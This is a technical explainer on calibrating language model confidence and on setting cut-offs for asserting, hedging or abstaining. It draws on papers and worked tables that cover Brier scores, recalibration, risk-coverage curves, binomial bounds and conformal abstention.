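In a recent mathematics experiment, a model's stated probabilities ranked problems usefully but were far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its probability for each. Of the 87 that proved to be clear and still open, the model settled 9, or 10%. Its average stated probability was 62%. The AUROC was 0.714, about the same as in the invented table.

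That ranking is useful to a mathematician with limited computing time. The 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 0.75 produced 4 of the 9 solutions, a success rate more than three times that of the rest. But the stated probabilities are too high to use with the cut-offs from the running example. The most successful group with more than one conjecture was the eight at 0.80 to 0.89, and the model settled only three of those, well short of the lower cut-off of 0.60. Calibrated probabilities would still be right after the model picked the conjectures itself, so that selection doesn't excuse the gap. The model made these forecasts before any attempt, and its confidence in a finished answer might be better calibrated.

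### Calibration alone is not enough

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for choosing whether to assert, hedge or abstain. In the table, 662 of the 1,000 answers are right. A system that reported a confidence of 0.662 for every answer would be calibrated, since 66.2% of the answers are correct. But 0.662 falls in the hedge band, so the system would hedge on every question.

What such a system lacks is resolution, the extent to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which the previous section introduced as a squared distance, captures both properties when averaged over many answers. It splits into three parts:

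Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on the overall share right, and is 0.662 × 0.338 = 0.224 here. Resolution is the average squared distance between each row's share right and the overall share, which is 0.029. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each row's reported confidence and its share right, which is 0.016. The reported scores therefore have a Brier score of 0.212, where lower is better. Recalibration removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.195. It can't add resolution, because it adds no new information about which answers are right.

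The system that always reports 0.662 has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.224, worse than that of the overconfident scores. Yet it hedges on every question, which gives a payoff of 0.093, compared with 0.076 for the overconfident scores. The Brier score and the payoffs rank the two systems differently because the overconfident system makes its worst mistake right at the upper cut-off.

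### Only errors that cross a cut-off matter

The reported probabilities are too high in all five rows of the table, but they lead to the wrong mode in only two. The answers reported at 0.80 are right 66% of the time. Both figures fall in the hedge band, so the error of 14 percentage points adds no loss. The 200 answers reported at 0.90 account for 0.095 of the total loss of 0.107 per question.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, built a definition on this observation. They call a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions if the average loss implied by its predictions equals the actual average loss, for every loss function in the set and every decision rule that is optimal for one of them. A decision-maker with one of these loss functions then can't do better by using a rule that is optimal for another, and knows the average loss in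 advance. The reported scores in the table provide neither guarantee, since cut-offs meant for more heavily penalized errors would have produced better results and the forecast of 0.37 was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top candidate is equivalent to decision calibration for losses where a right answer scores 0, a wrong one scores 1, and "I don't know" scores a fixed value from 0 to 1. So ordinary calibration is enough for every policy of asserting or abstaining, whatever the loss for abstaining. It is also enough for policies that hedge, because the loss for a hedged answer depends only on whether the answer is right.

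A system with one fixed pair of cut-offs needs less than full calibration. Within each band set by the cut-offs, the expected payoff is linear in *p*, so the payoff forecast is correct if the average confidence equals the share of answers that are right. But a band that meets this condition may still contain overconfident answers balanced by underconfident ones, and a finer rule could then do better.

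The equivalence assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad. If one wrong drug dose is slightly low and another is ten times too high, the system needs probabilities for the particular errors as well as the probability of being right. Zhao and colleagues note that calibrating a distribution over many possible answers can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of answers. Their algorithm avoids this by limiting how many actions the decision-maker can choose from.

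For a fixed set of payoffs, the loss from miscalibration is the amount that recalibration would add, which is 0.107 in the table. Later theory uses this loss to measure calibration error. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* defines the calibration decision loss as the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) shows that for any one decision, many groups of predictions contribute far less to this loss than their calibration gap would suggest. The rows at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.98, for example, contribute nothing.

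### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this as the only confidence signal that exists without anyone having to elicit or interpret it. But it measures the probability of one exact wording, so the probability of a single answer is split among phrasings such as "1906", "in 1906" and "It opened in 1906". Longer answers also get lower products, so researchers often use a per-token average instead. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

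P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The system shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked the true-or-false question in a fresh conversation and averaged over both orders of the two options to cancel out any preference for the option listed first. A related signal, P(IK), comes from asking whether the model knows the answer before it gives one, so P(IK) doesn't refer to a particular proposed answer.

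Stated confidence needs only a prompt, so it works with any model. Agreement among samples needs several answers to the same question, grouped by meaning. If seven out of ten answers are 1906, the raw score is 0.7. A trained probe, a small add-on trained to predict whether an answer is correct, needs access to the model's internal states.

These signals can differ sharply for the same model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations that called for doubt. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. A developer who measures one signal therefore learns little about a deployed system that uses another.

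A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers either as the model's own reply or inside the user's message. On average, confidence was higher for the model's own reply by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". Presenting the candidate answer as the user's suggestion therefore reduces overconfidence without any training. The size of the benefit in a real system is less clear, because the researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which were wrong, while a response policy uses only the model's confidence in the answer it prefers.

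### Fitting the map

Raw scores are seldom calibrated, whichever signal the designer chooses. Recalibration uses labelled answers to fit a map from the raw score *s* to a probability *p*. There are three standard ways to fit this map.

Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, works on log-odds:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *A* log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *B*.

The slope *A* shrinks or stretches the scores, and *B* shifts them all up or down. With *A* = 0.75 and *B* = −0.47, the reported scores in the table become 0.42, 0.54, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92. Each is within about two percentage points of the share right and falls in the correct band.

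Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the temperature *T*. For a single score, it sets *B* to 0 and *A* to 1/*T*. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), which is exactly right for those answers. But 0.98 becomes 0.875, just below the upper cut-off, so the system no longer asserts any answers. A temperature of 1.87, which gives the best logarithmic score on these answers, maps 0.98 to 0.889, and the system asserts those answers again. Temperature scaling also can't move a score across 0.50, so it can't lower 0.55 to the correct 0.42.

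Isotonic regression finds the rising (or level) sequence of steps closest to the labelled data. In the table, the share right already rises from row to row, so isotonic regression would return those shares unchanged. If two equally sized neighbouring groups were out of order, say 50% right at a score of 0.55 and 45% at 0.70, it would merge them at 47.5%. Because it doesn't assume any formula, it is more likely to fit noise when labels are scarce.

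Moon measured how many labels isotonic regression needs in one case. The model was OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, and the scoring gave 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, which puts the cut-off for answering at 0.75. Answering whenever raw P(True) exceeded the cut-off scored −0.887 per question, far worse than never answering. Recalibrating with 100 labelled answers raised the score to −0.042, and 200 labels raised it to 0.023. Using all 2,540 labels raised it only to 0.036, so the first 200 brought most of the benefit, though even the best score was only slightly better than never answering.

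### What an average can hide

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The gaps in the table are 0.13, 0.14, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.06, so the ECE is 0.124.

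The ECE is of little use for judging a particular policy. A temperature of 2 lowers it from 0.124 to 0.040, a large improvement by the usual standard, but leaves no answers in the assert band. Miscalibration at the cut-off can also affect too few answers to change the ECE much. If 5% of answers have a gap of 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, they add less than 0.01 to the ECE, even if they make up most of what the system asserts. The choice of bins matters too, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. A system that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though that confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

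*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a real example of this when models had to fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1 had the same average calibration error, 0.12, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini-3.1's was 0.12. A policy of asserting only at that level would therefore suit GPT-5.2 much better, which the averages don't show. An evaluator who knows the cut-offs should therefore report the share of correct answers in each confidence band, and just above and below each cut-off.

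Coarse scores are another problem that recalibration can't solve. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence scores from 0 to 100 and found that they used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. For each model, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

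A recalibration map takes only the stated score as input, so it assigns the same probability to every answer with the same score. It maps all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at 100 to 0.79, which is in the hedge band. No score is higher than 100, so the assert band is empty unless answers at some lower score turn out to be more accurate. Thousands of the answers at 100 may deserve a plain assertion, but they can't be identified from the stated score.

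Asking for confidence on a different scale helps only a little. One measure scores how much of the available information about correctness a model's confidence captures, with 1 meaning all of it. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with a scale from 0 to 20. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models' stated confidence still clustered near the top. It would probably help more to add a signal with finer gradations, such as P(True) or agreement among samples, to split up the large groups of answers with the same stated confidence.

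### How well calibrated are current models?

Developers seldom publish how well their models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the release documents of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. Results from independent tests vary widely with the questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read values from images of charts and tables and to state their confidence. The results can be compared with those from the harder tasks above.

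| Source | Model and questions | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | Fable 5, charts | 89% | 97% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol, charts | 98% | 97% |
| Sánchez | Gemini-3.1-Pro, charts | 98% | 84% |
| Dai and Wang | GPT-5.2, answers stated at 95 | 95% | 85% |
| Dai and Wang | Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers stated at 100 | 100% | 79% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

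Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol appear both near the top of the table, where stated confidence almost matches accuracy, and at the bottom, where it is six times too high. A model can therefore be called "well calibrated" only on a named set of questions. Even there, average confidence can match average accuracy while the model is miscalibrated at particular levels of confidence.

Models are still very overconfident on difficult questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists each model's accuracy and a calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The leading model answers 54.8% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. A model with 46.4% accuracy that reported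 100% confidence on every answer would have an error of about 54, so the third model is hardly better calibrated than that. When the exam first appeared, models typically had accuracy below 10% and errors above 80. Errors have since fallen, but some of that fall was inevitable as accuracy rose.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Five had a worse Brier score than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

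The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy and resolution. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right and scored 0.103. If each had always stated their average accuracy as their confidence, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and the model 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was better (lower) than this baseline by 0.103, and the model's by only 0.040. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative for choosing whether to assert, hedge or abstain.

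### What post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give replies that people like, but tends to make its confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on a multiple-choice test, using token probabilities. In the chat format that users see, the tuned versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average, but their ECE was 16 points higher. ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. The training accounted for most of the rise and the chat format for the rest. One explanation, which the paper takes from earlier work, is that the reward models used in post-training give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

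A developer can repair more of this damage if the model still tends to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Moon followed four open models through the stages of post-training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and preference tuning, in which it learns from comparisons between replies. Accuracy barely changed. The models still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before, so rescaling their probabilities with a fitted temperature removed almost all the extra calibration error.

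*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.135 and 0.809 after reinforcement learning on the same data. A recalibration map could close the gap in ECE, but not the gap in ranking, which AUROC measures.

For models that reason at length before answering, the effect also depends on when the system reads the confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three training methods on mathematics problems. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own output, gave the most useful confidence before reasoning began, but that confidence could become inversely related to correctness later in the reasoning. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for comparing completed attempts. A map fitted to confidence at one point in the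 reasoning may therefore be wrong at another.

Post-training does not have to make a model overconfident. *CALIBER* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers as well as calibrated confidence before and after reasoning. Every new version of a deployed model therefore needs a new calibration check, even if its accuracy has improved.

### What does the probability apply to in a long answer?

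A reply about the Simplon Tunnel might contain ten claims, such as the year it opened, its length and its two ends. If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being right and they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. With the cut-offs from the running example, a system would assert every claim if it judged them one at a time, but it would abstain if it judged the reply as a whole, because 0.599 is just below the 0.60 cut-off.

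The claim is usually the more useful unit. A reader who wants the opening year gains nothing when the system withholds it because the length is uncertain. Judging claims separately also lets the system state some plainly, hedge others and leave out the rest. The whole reply is the better unit when one error makes all of it useless, as in a proof or a set of instructions. The designer then can't simply multiply the claims' probabilities, because errors often occur together. If the system has confused the Simplon with another tunnel, most of the ten claims will be wrong.

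*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to attach a confidence to each claim. Rewarding whole replies worked badly, because replies differed more in what they claimed than in how well calibrated they were. The researchers instead made corrected copies of replies, lowering confidence that was too high for false claims and raising confidence that was too low for true ones. They then trained the model to prefer the corrected copies to the originals. A threshold on the confidence figures can then select which claims to keep.

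Defining a claim is still a matter of judgement. "The tunnel opened in 1906 and runs from Brig to Iselle" could count as one claim, two or three, and the more a claim includes, the lower its probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard defining confidence and correctness in open-ended text as an unsolved problem. Until there is a standard, calibration figures for long answers can be compared only between systems that divide text into claims the same way.

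## How are cut-offs set to meet an error target, and how many answers does that cost?

The person responsible for a service may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to say how bad a mistake is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver when it is unsure. The harm of an unnecessary handover is hard to compare with the harm of an error, so the paper's method lets the user name a tolerable error rate, then searches for the cut-off that meets it while allowing as many answers as possible.

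Meeting an error target means leaving some questions unanswered. Suppose a system is given 1,000 questions, and its calibrated confidence is 0.95 on 300 of them, 0.85 on 200, 0.70 on 200, 0.50 on 150 and 0.20 on 150. For now, it can only assert or abstain.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective error rate | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
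| 0.20 | 100% | 300 | 30% | – |
| 0.50 | 85% | 180 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 105 | 15% | 1 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 45 | 9% | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 30% | 15 | 5% | 5.7 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Dropping the 150 least certain answers avoids 120 errors and loses 30 right answers. Cutting coverage from 50% to 30% avoids 30 errors and loses 170 right answers. Abstaining on the remaining 300 questions too would lose 19 right answers for each error avoided.

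This system cannot meet an error target below 5%, because even its 300 most confident answers are wrong 5% of the time. To meet a 3% target, it would have to abstain on every question. The designer would need a more accurate model, or a confidence signal that ranks some of those 300 answers above others.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots the selective error rate against coverage. Changing the cut-off moves a system along its curve. In this example, the error rate rises from 5% at 30% coverage to 30% at full coverage.

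In 1970, Chow used a slightly different graph, which plots wrong answers as a share of all questions against the share of questions the system rejects. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2018) recounts that the steepness of this curve at any point equals 1 minus the cut-off. In the table, withholding the 200 answers at 0.70 removes 60 errors, or 0.30 per answer withheld. The steepness at successive steps is 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so each step removes fewer errors per answer withheld than the one before.

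A designer who knows the payoffs can use this to decide when to stop withholding answers. In the running example, a right assertion earns 1 and a wrong one loses 4, so the cut-off without hedging is 0.80. The system should keep withholding answers while the steepness is above 0.20, which means stopping at 50% coverage. The last column of the table supports the same stopping point, because one error cancels out four right answers, so avoiding it is worth giving up 2.3 right answers but not 5.7.

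The risk-coverage curve plots errors as a share of the answers given, so its slope is (*e* − *r*)/*k* rather than 1 minus the cut-off. Here *e* is the chance that the next answer admitted is wrong, *r* is the current selective error rate and *k* is the coverage. At 50% coverage, the next answers have a confidence of 0.70, so the slope is (0.30 − 0.09)/0.5 = 0.42. Each extra percentage point of coverage therefore adds about 0.4 percentage points to the selective error rate.

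Two systems are hard to compare if they answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This doesn't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They address this by comparing error rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

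When both systems have a full curve, researchers often compare the areas under the curves. Each area is the average selective error rate over all levels of coverage. For the 1,000 questions, the area is about 0.12. Withholding answers at random would give 0.30, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one would give 0.05. But the area gives as much weight to a coverage of 5% as to the coverage the service will use, so it's a poor guide for someone who already has a target.

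At a fixed coverage, a system can lower its error rate only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues measured both. Averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when confidence was measured by the model's raw token probabilities, and 85% were wrong when it was measured by how far sampled answers agreed in meaning. Training the models for accuracy alone lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons at the same coverage, even though it often weakened the models' own confidence signals. If meeting an error target would mean withholding too many answers, improving the model or the confidence measure is therefore a better option than moving the cut-off again.

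### Do hedged answers count?

With hedging allowed, the payoffs from the running example give a lower cut-off of 0.60 and an upper cut-off of 0.886. The table shows the results of applying them to the same 1,000 questions, with the number of wrong answers in brackets.

| Policy | Asserted | Hedged | Abstained | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert, hedge or abstain | 300 (15) | 400 (90) | 300 | 330 |
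| Assert or abstain | 500 (45) | – | 500 | 275 |
| Always assert | 1,000 (300) | – | 0 | −500 |

The three-band policy has a coverage of 70% and a selective error rate of 15% if hedged answers count as answered, or 30% and 5% if they don't. The two-mode policy has 50% and 9%. So adding the hedge band raises or lowers coverage by 20 points, depending on how hedged answers are counted. All three pairs of figures lie on the same risk-coverage curve, because the curve depends only on the order in which the system accepts answers.

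It is safest to report both pairs. If a single figure must be compared with an error target, it should include hedged answers unless there is evidence that readers treat them with more caution. A developer who leaves them out could meet any target by hedging every doubtful answer. In this example, the 400 hedged answers contain 90 of the 105 errors.

When the penalty for errors is five times as large, the cut-offs are 0.882 for hedging and 0.975 for asserting. The system then asserts nothing, hedges the 300 answers with a probability of 0.95 and leaves 700 questions unanswered, for a score of 103.5. If it kept its old cut-offs, it would score −234. A system that couldn't hedge would have a cut-off of 20/21, or 0.952, and would answer nothing, even though 285 of the 300 answers at 0.95 are right.

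### A cut-off of 0.90 doesn't mean a 10% error rate

If a system's confidence is calibrated, asserting only at 0.90 and above limits the chance of error in each assertion to 10%. The average error rate is usually lower, because most assertions are above the cut-off. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.90 and 1, 5% of the assertions are wrong. In the three-band policy above, the upper cut-off of 0.886 allows a chance of error of up to 11.4%, but the actual rate is 5%. A system's error rate can exceed the limit set by its cut-off only if the system is overconfident.

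The mistake also matters in the other direction. Suppose a manager wants at most 10% of assertions to be wrong, and the designer asserts as many answers as that allows. The 500 answers at 0.85 and above have an error rate of only 9%, so the designer can add 25 of the answers at 0.70 and still meet the target. Each of those 25 has a 30% chance of being wrong, and asserting it loses half a point on average under the running example's payoffs.

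The number of low-confidence answers that an average error target allows depends on how many easy questions there are. If 300 more questions at 0.95 arrived, the same 10% target would allow 100 answers at 0.70 instead of 25. Each person who receives one of those answers would still face a 30% chance of error, however many easy questions other people asked. A limit on the average suits an operator who has to report an overall error rate. Someone who cares about the reader of a particular answer should set the cut-off from the payoffs and use the error rate to check that the confidence estimates are accurate.

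### How much labelled data does a target need?

So far we have assumed that the true error rates are known. In practice, a designer has to estimate them from a limited set of answers marked right or wrong, and allow for chance error in the estimates. The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Fix a target error rate, and a small probability δ of wrongly concluding that the system meets it.
2. For each candidate cut-off, count the labelled answers at or above it and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
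3. Use the lowest cut-off whose bound is below the target. If none passes, abstain on everything or collect more data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies this procedure to language models. The procedure works with any uncertainty score, calibrated or not, because the guarantee comes from the labelled answers. A poor score lowers coverage, but the guarantee still holds.

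Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial bound. If *k* of *n* answers are wrong, the bound is the error rate *x* at which a sample with *k* errors or fewer would have a probability of only δ:

∑ C(*n*, *j*) *x*^*j* (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ, with *j* running from 0 to *k*.

When there are no errors, this reduces to (1 − *x*)^*n* = δ, which gives the smallest sample that can support a target. The table uses δ = 0.05, which corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level.

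| Error rate to be shown | Answers needed, none wrong | Labelled questions needed at 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | about 200 |
| Below 1% | 299 | about 1,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10,000 |

The number of answers needed is roughly three divided by the target error rate. The middle column counts only answers that pass the cut-off, so testing also takes more work when the cut-off is strict. Someone has to mark even the answers the system would have withheld, or at least run the system on enough questions to find the ones it would answer.

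These are minimum figures, and a system needs an error rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing with so few answers. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is 55%. If it's 4%, still below the 5% target, the chance is 9%. A larger sample can contain some errors. For the 5% target, one error is acceptable among 93 answers, two among 124 and three among 153.

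Here is what happens if the 1,000 questions are a labelled sample and the errors come out exactly as expected.

| Cut-off | Answers | Wrong | Measured error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.85 | 500 | 45 | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| 0.70 | 700 | 105 | 15.0% | 17.4% |

With a target of 10%, the measured rates would allow a cut-off of 0.85 and a coverage of 50%, with no hedging. The bounds allow only a cut-off of 0.95 and a coverage of 30%. The designer loses 200 answers per 1,000 questions only because the sample is too small to prove that the error rate above 0.85 really is below 10%. With a measured error rate of 9%, it would take about 2,500 labelled answers above the cut-off, from about 5,000 questions, to show that the true rate is below 10%.

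All of this assumes that the answers are graded correctly. If a grader accepts one in five wrong answers, a true error rate of 5% is measured as 4%, and more data from the same grader would not reveal the difference.

### Trying many cut-offs

A bound with a δ of 0.05 fails at most 5% of the time for a cut-off fixed in advance. A designer who tries many cut-offs and keeps the lowest that passes is more likely to choose one that passed by chance. With five candidates, the probability that at least one passes despite exceeding the error target could be as high as 25%.

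The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidate cut-offs. The number of answers needed grows slowly as candidates are added. If every answer is correct, showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 answers for a single cut-off, 90 for five candidates and 149 for a hundred.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to reduce the number of candidate cut-offs they test. Their algorithm sorts the *m* labelled examples by confidence, tests the middle one as a cut-off, and then repeats the process in the stricter or more lenient half. That takes about log₂ *m* tests, so for 5,000 examples they divide δ by 13.

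They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that got about 6.5% of them wrong. They used about 5,000 images to set the cut-off and another 5,000 to check it, with δ set to 0.001.

| Target error rate | Coverage on new images | Error rate on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

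Cutting the error rate from 6.5% to below 5% meant leaving only 4% of the images unanswered, while getting it below 1% meant leaving 21% unanswered. As Chow's relation predicts, the lower the error rate already is, the more answers must be given up to reduce it further. To guarantee an error rate below 1% while allowing for luck, the algorithm had to find a cut-off with an error rate of 0.79% on the calibration images (first row).

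*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of cut-off as a hypothesis-testing problem. For each cut-off, the hypothesis is that the error rate is above the target, and the designer may use the cut-off if the test rejects that hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the target. In the sample of 1,000, with a target of 10%, the p-value is about 0.001 for the cut-off of 0.95 and 0.25 for the cut-off of 0.85. So even if the true error rate at 0.85 were 10%, 45 or fewer errors in 500 would occur about one time in four.

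They avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The designer starts with the strictest cut-off, tests each in turn with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. There is no need to divide δ among the tests, because an unacceptable cut-off can be accepted only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes, which happens with a probability of at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this gave much better results than the Bonferroni correction.

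The drawback is that the sequence can end at the first test. A very strict cut-off may let through only 20 labelled answers, and even if all 20 are right, the p-value for an error target of 10% is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. The test fails, and the designer never reaches the more lenient cut-offs that would have passed. In their experiment on ImageNet, a large image collection, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded any cut-off that let through fewer than 25 calibration images.

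Another approach uses separate data to avoid dividing δ among several cut-offs. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to decide which mathematical answers to accept, offers both options. One applies the binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction to a list of cut-offs fixed beforehand. The other picks a promising cut-off on development data and tests only that one on fresh data, so it needs no correction. The guarantee covers the whole frozen system, including how it generates candidates and searches for proofs, so it no longer holds if a developer changes the prompt afterwards.

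A policy with a hedge band needs two cut-offs, and *Learn then Test* allows several targets at once. Suppose the designer wants at most 10% of assertions and at most 20% of all answers, including hedged ones, to be wrong. If the designer gives each target half of δ and tests cut-offs from strict to lenient, the 1,000 labelled questions yield an upper cut-off of 0.95 and a lower one of 0.70. The system then asserts 300 answers, hedges 400 and abstains on 300, the same split as with the running payoffs. Other targets would imply other payoffs, which are worth working out. For example, if a target causes answers with a 0.85 probability of being right to be hedged instead of asserted, it implies that leaving out the warning loses at least 5.7 times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one.

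### Errors per answer and errors per question

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled examples to give a guarantee about the next example. It assumes only that the new example comes from the same source as the labelled ones, and nothing about how the model works. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". The paper's confidence score counts how many of the model's other sampled answers match the one it would give.

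The rule for the cut-off is short. With *n* labelled questions and a target of α, take the lowest cut-off for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The denominator is all the questions, including those on which the system abstains. The method therefore controls the share of questions that get a wrong answer, not the share of answers that are wrong. In the sample of 1,000, a cut-off of 0.85 gives 46/1,001, or 4.6%, which meets a target of 5%. But the system answers only half the questions, so 9% of its answers are wrong. A system that answered one question in ten and got half of those answers wrong would also meet the target.

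Which quantity is right depends on who is using it. An operator who wants to limit the number of wrong answers sent out per day can use errors per question. A reader who has just received an answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong, and errors per question can make that rate look much lower than it is. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call their quantity the hallucination rate, which makes the two easy to confuse.

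The reason for limiting errors per question, rather than the selective error rate, is that the conformal proof needs a quantity that moves in only one direction as the cut-off rises. Raising the cut-off can only remove wrong answers from the count, so errors per question never go up. The selective error rate can rise. If one of 20 answers is wrong, the rate is 5%, and withholding a right answer raises it to 1 in 19, or 5.3%.

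The conformal rule adds a safety margin of only about 1/*n*, which is 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 questions. A standard confidence margin is of the order of 1/√*n*, or 3.9 points for the same data and a δ of 0.05. But the conformal guarantee holds only on average over all the labelled samples the designer might have drawn. A particular sample may lead to a cut-off whose error rate is above the target, and the designer can't tell whether that has happened. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by splitting the data, setting a cut-off on each part and using the strictest. For a δ of 0.05, three parts are enough, but this guarantees only that errors per question stay below 2.7 times the target.

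In 2026, researchers tried to get a similar guarantee for errors per answer. One method, Linear Expectation Constraints, keeps a running total as the cut-off becomes more lenient. With a target of 10%, each right answer lowers the total by 0.1 and each wrong one raises it by 0.9, so a total of zero or less means the measured error rate meets the target. The method chooses the most lenient cut-off with a total of −1 or less. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which this rule misses its target. Because the total goes up and down, the most lenient cut-off that passes may have passed by luck.

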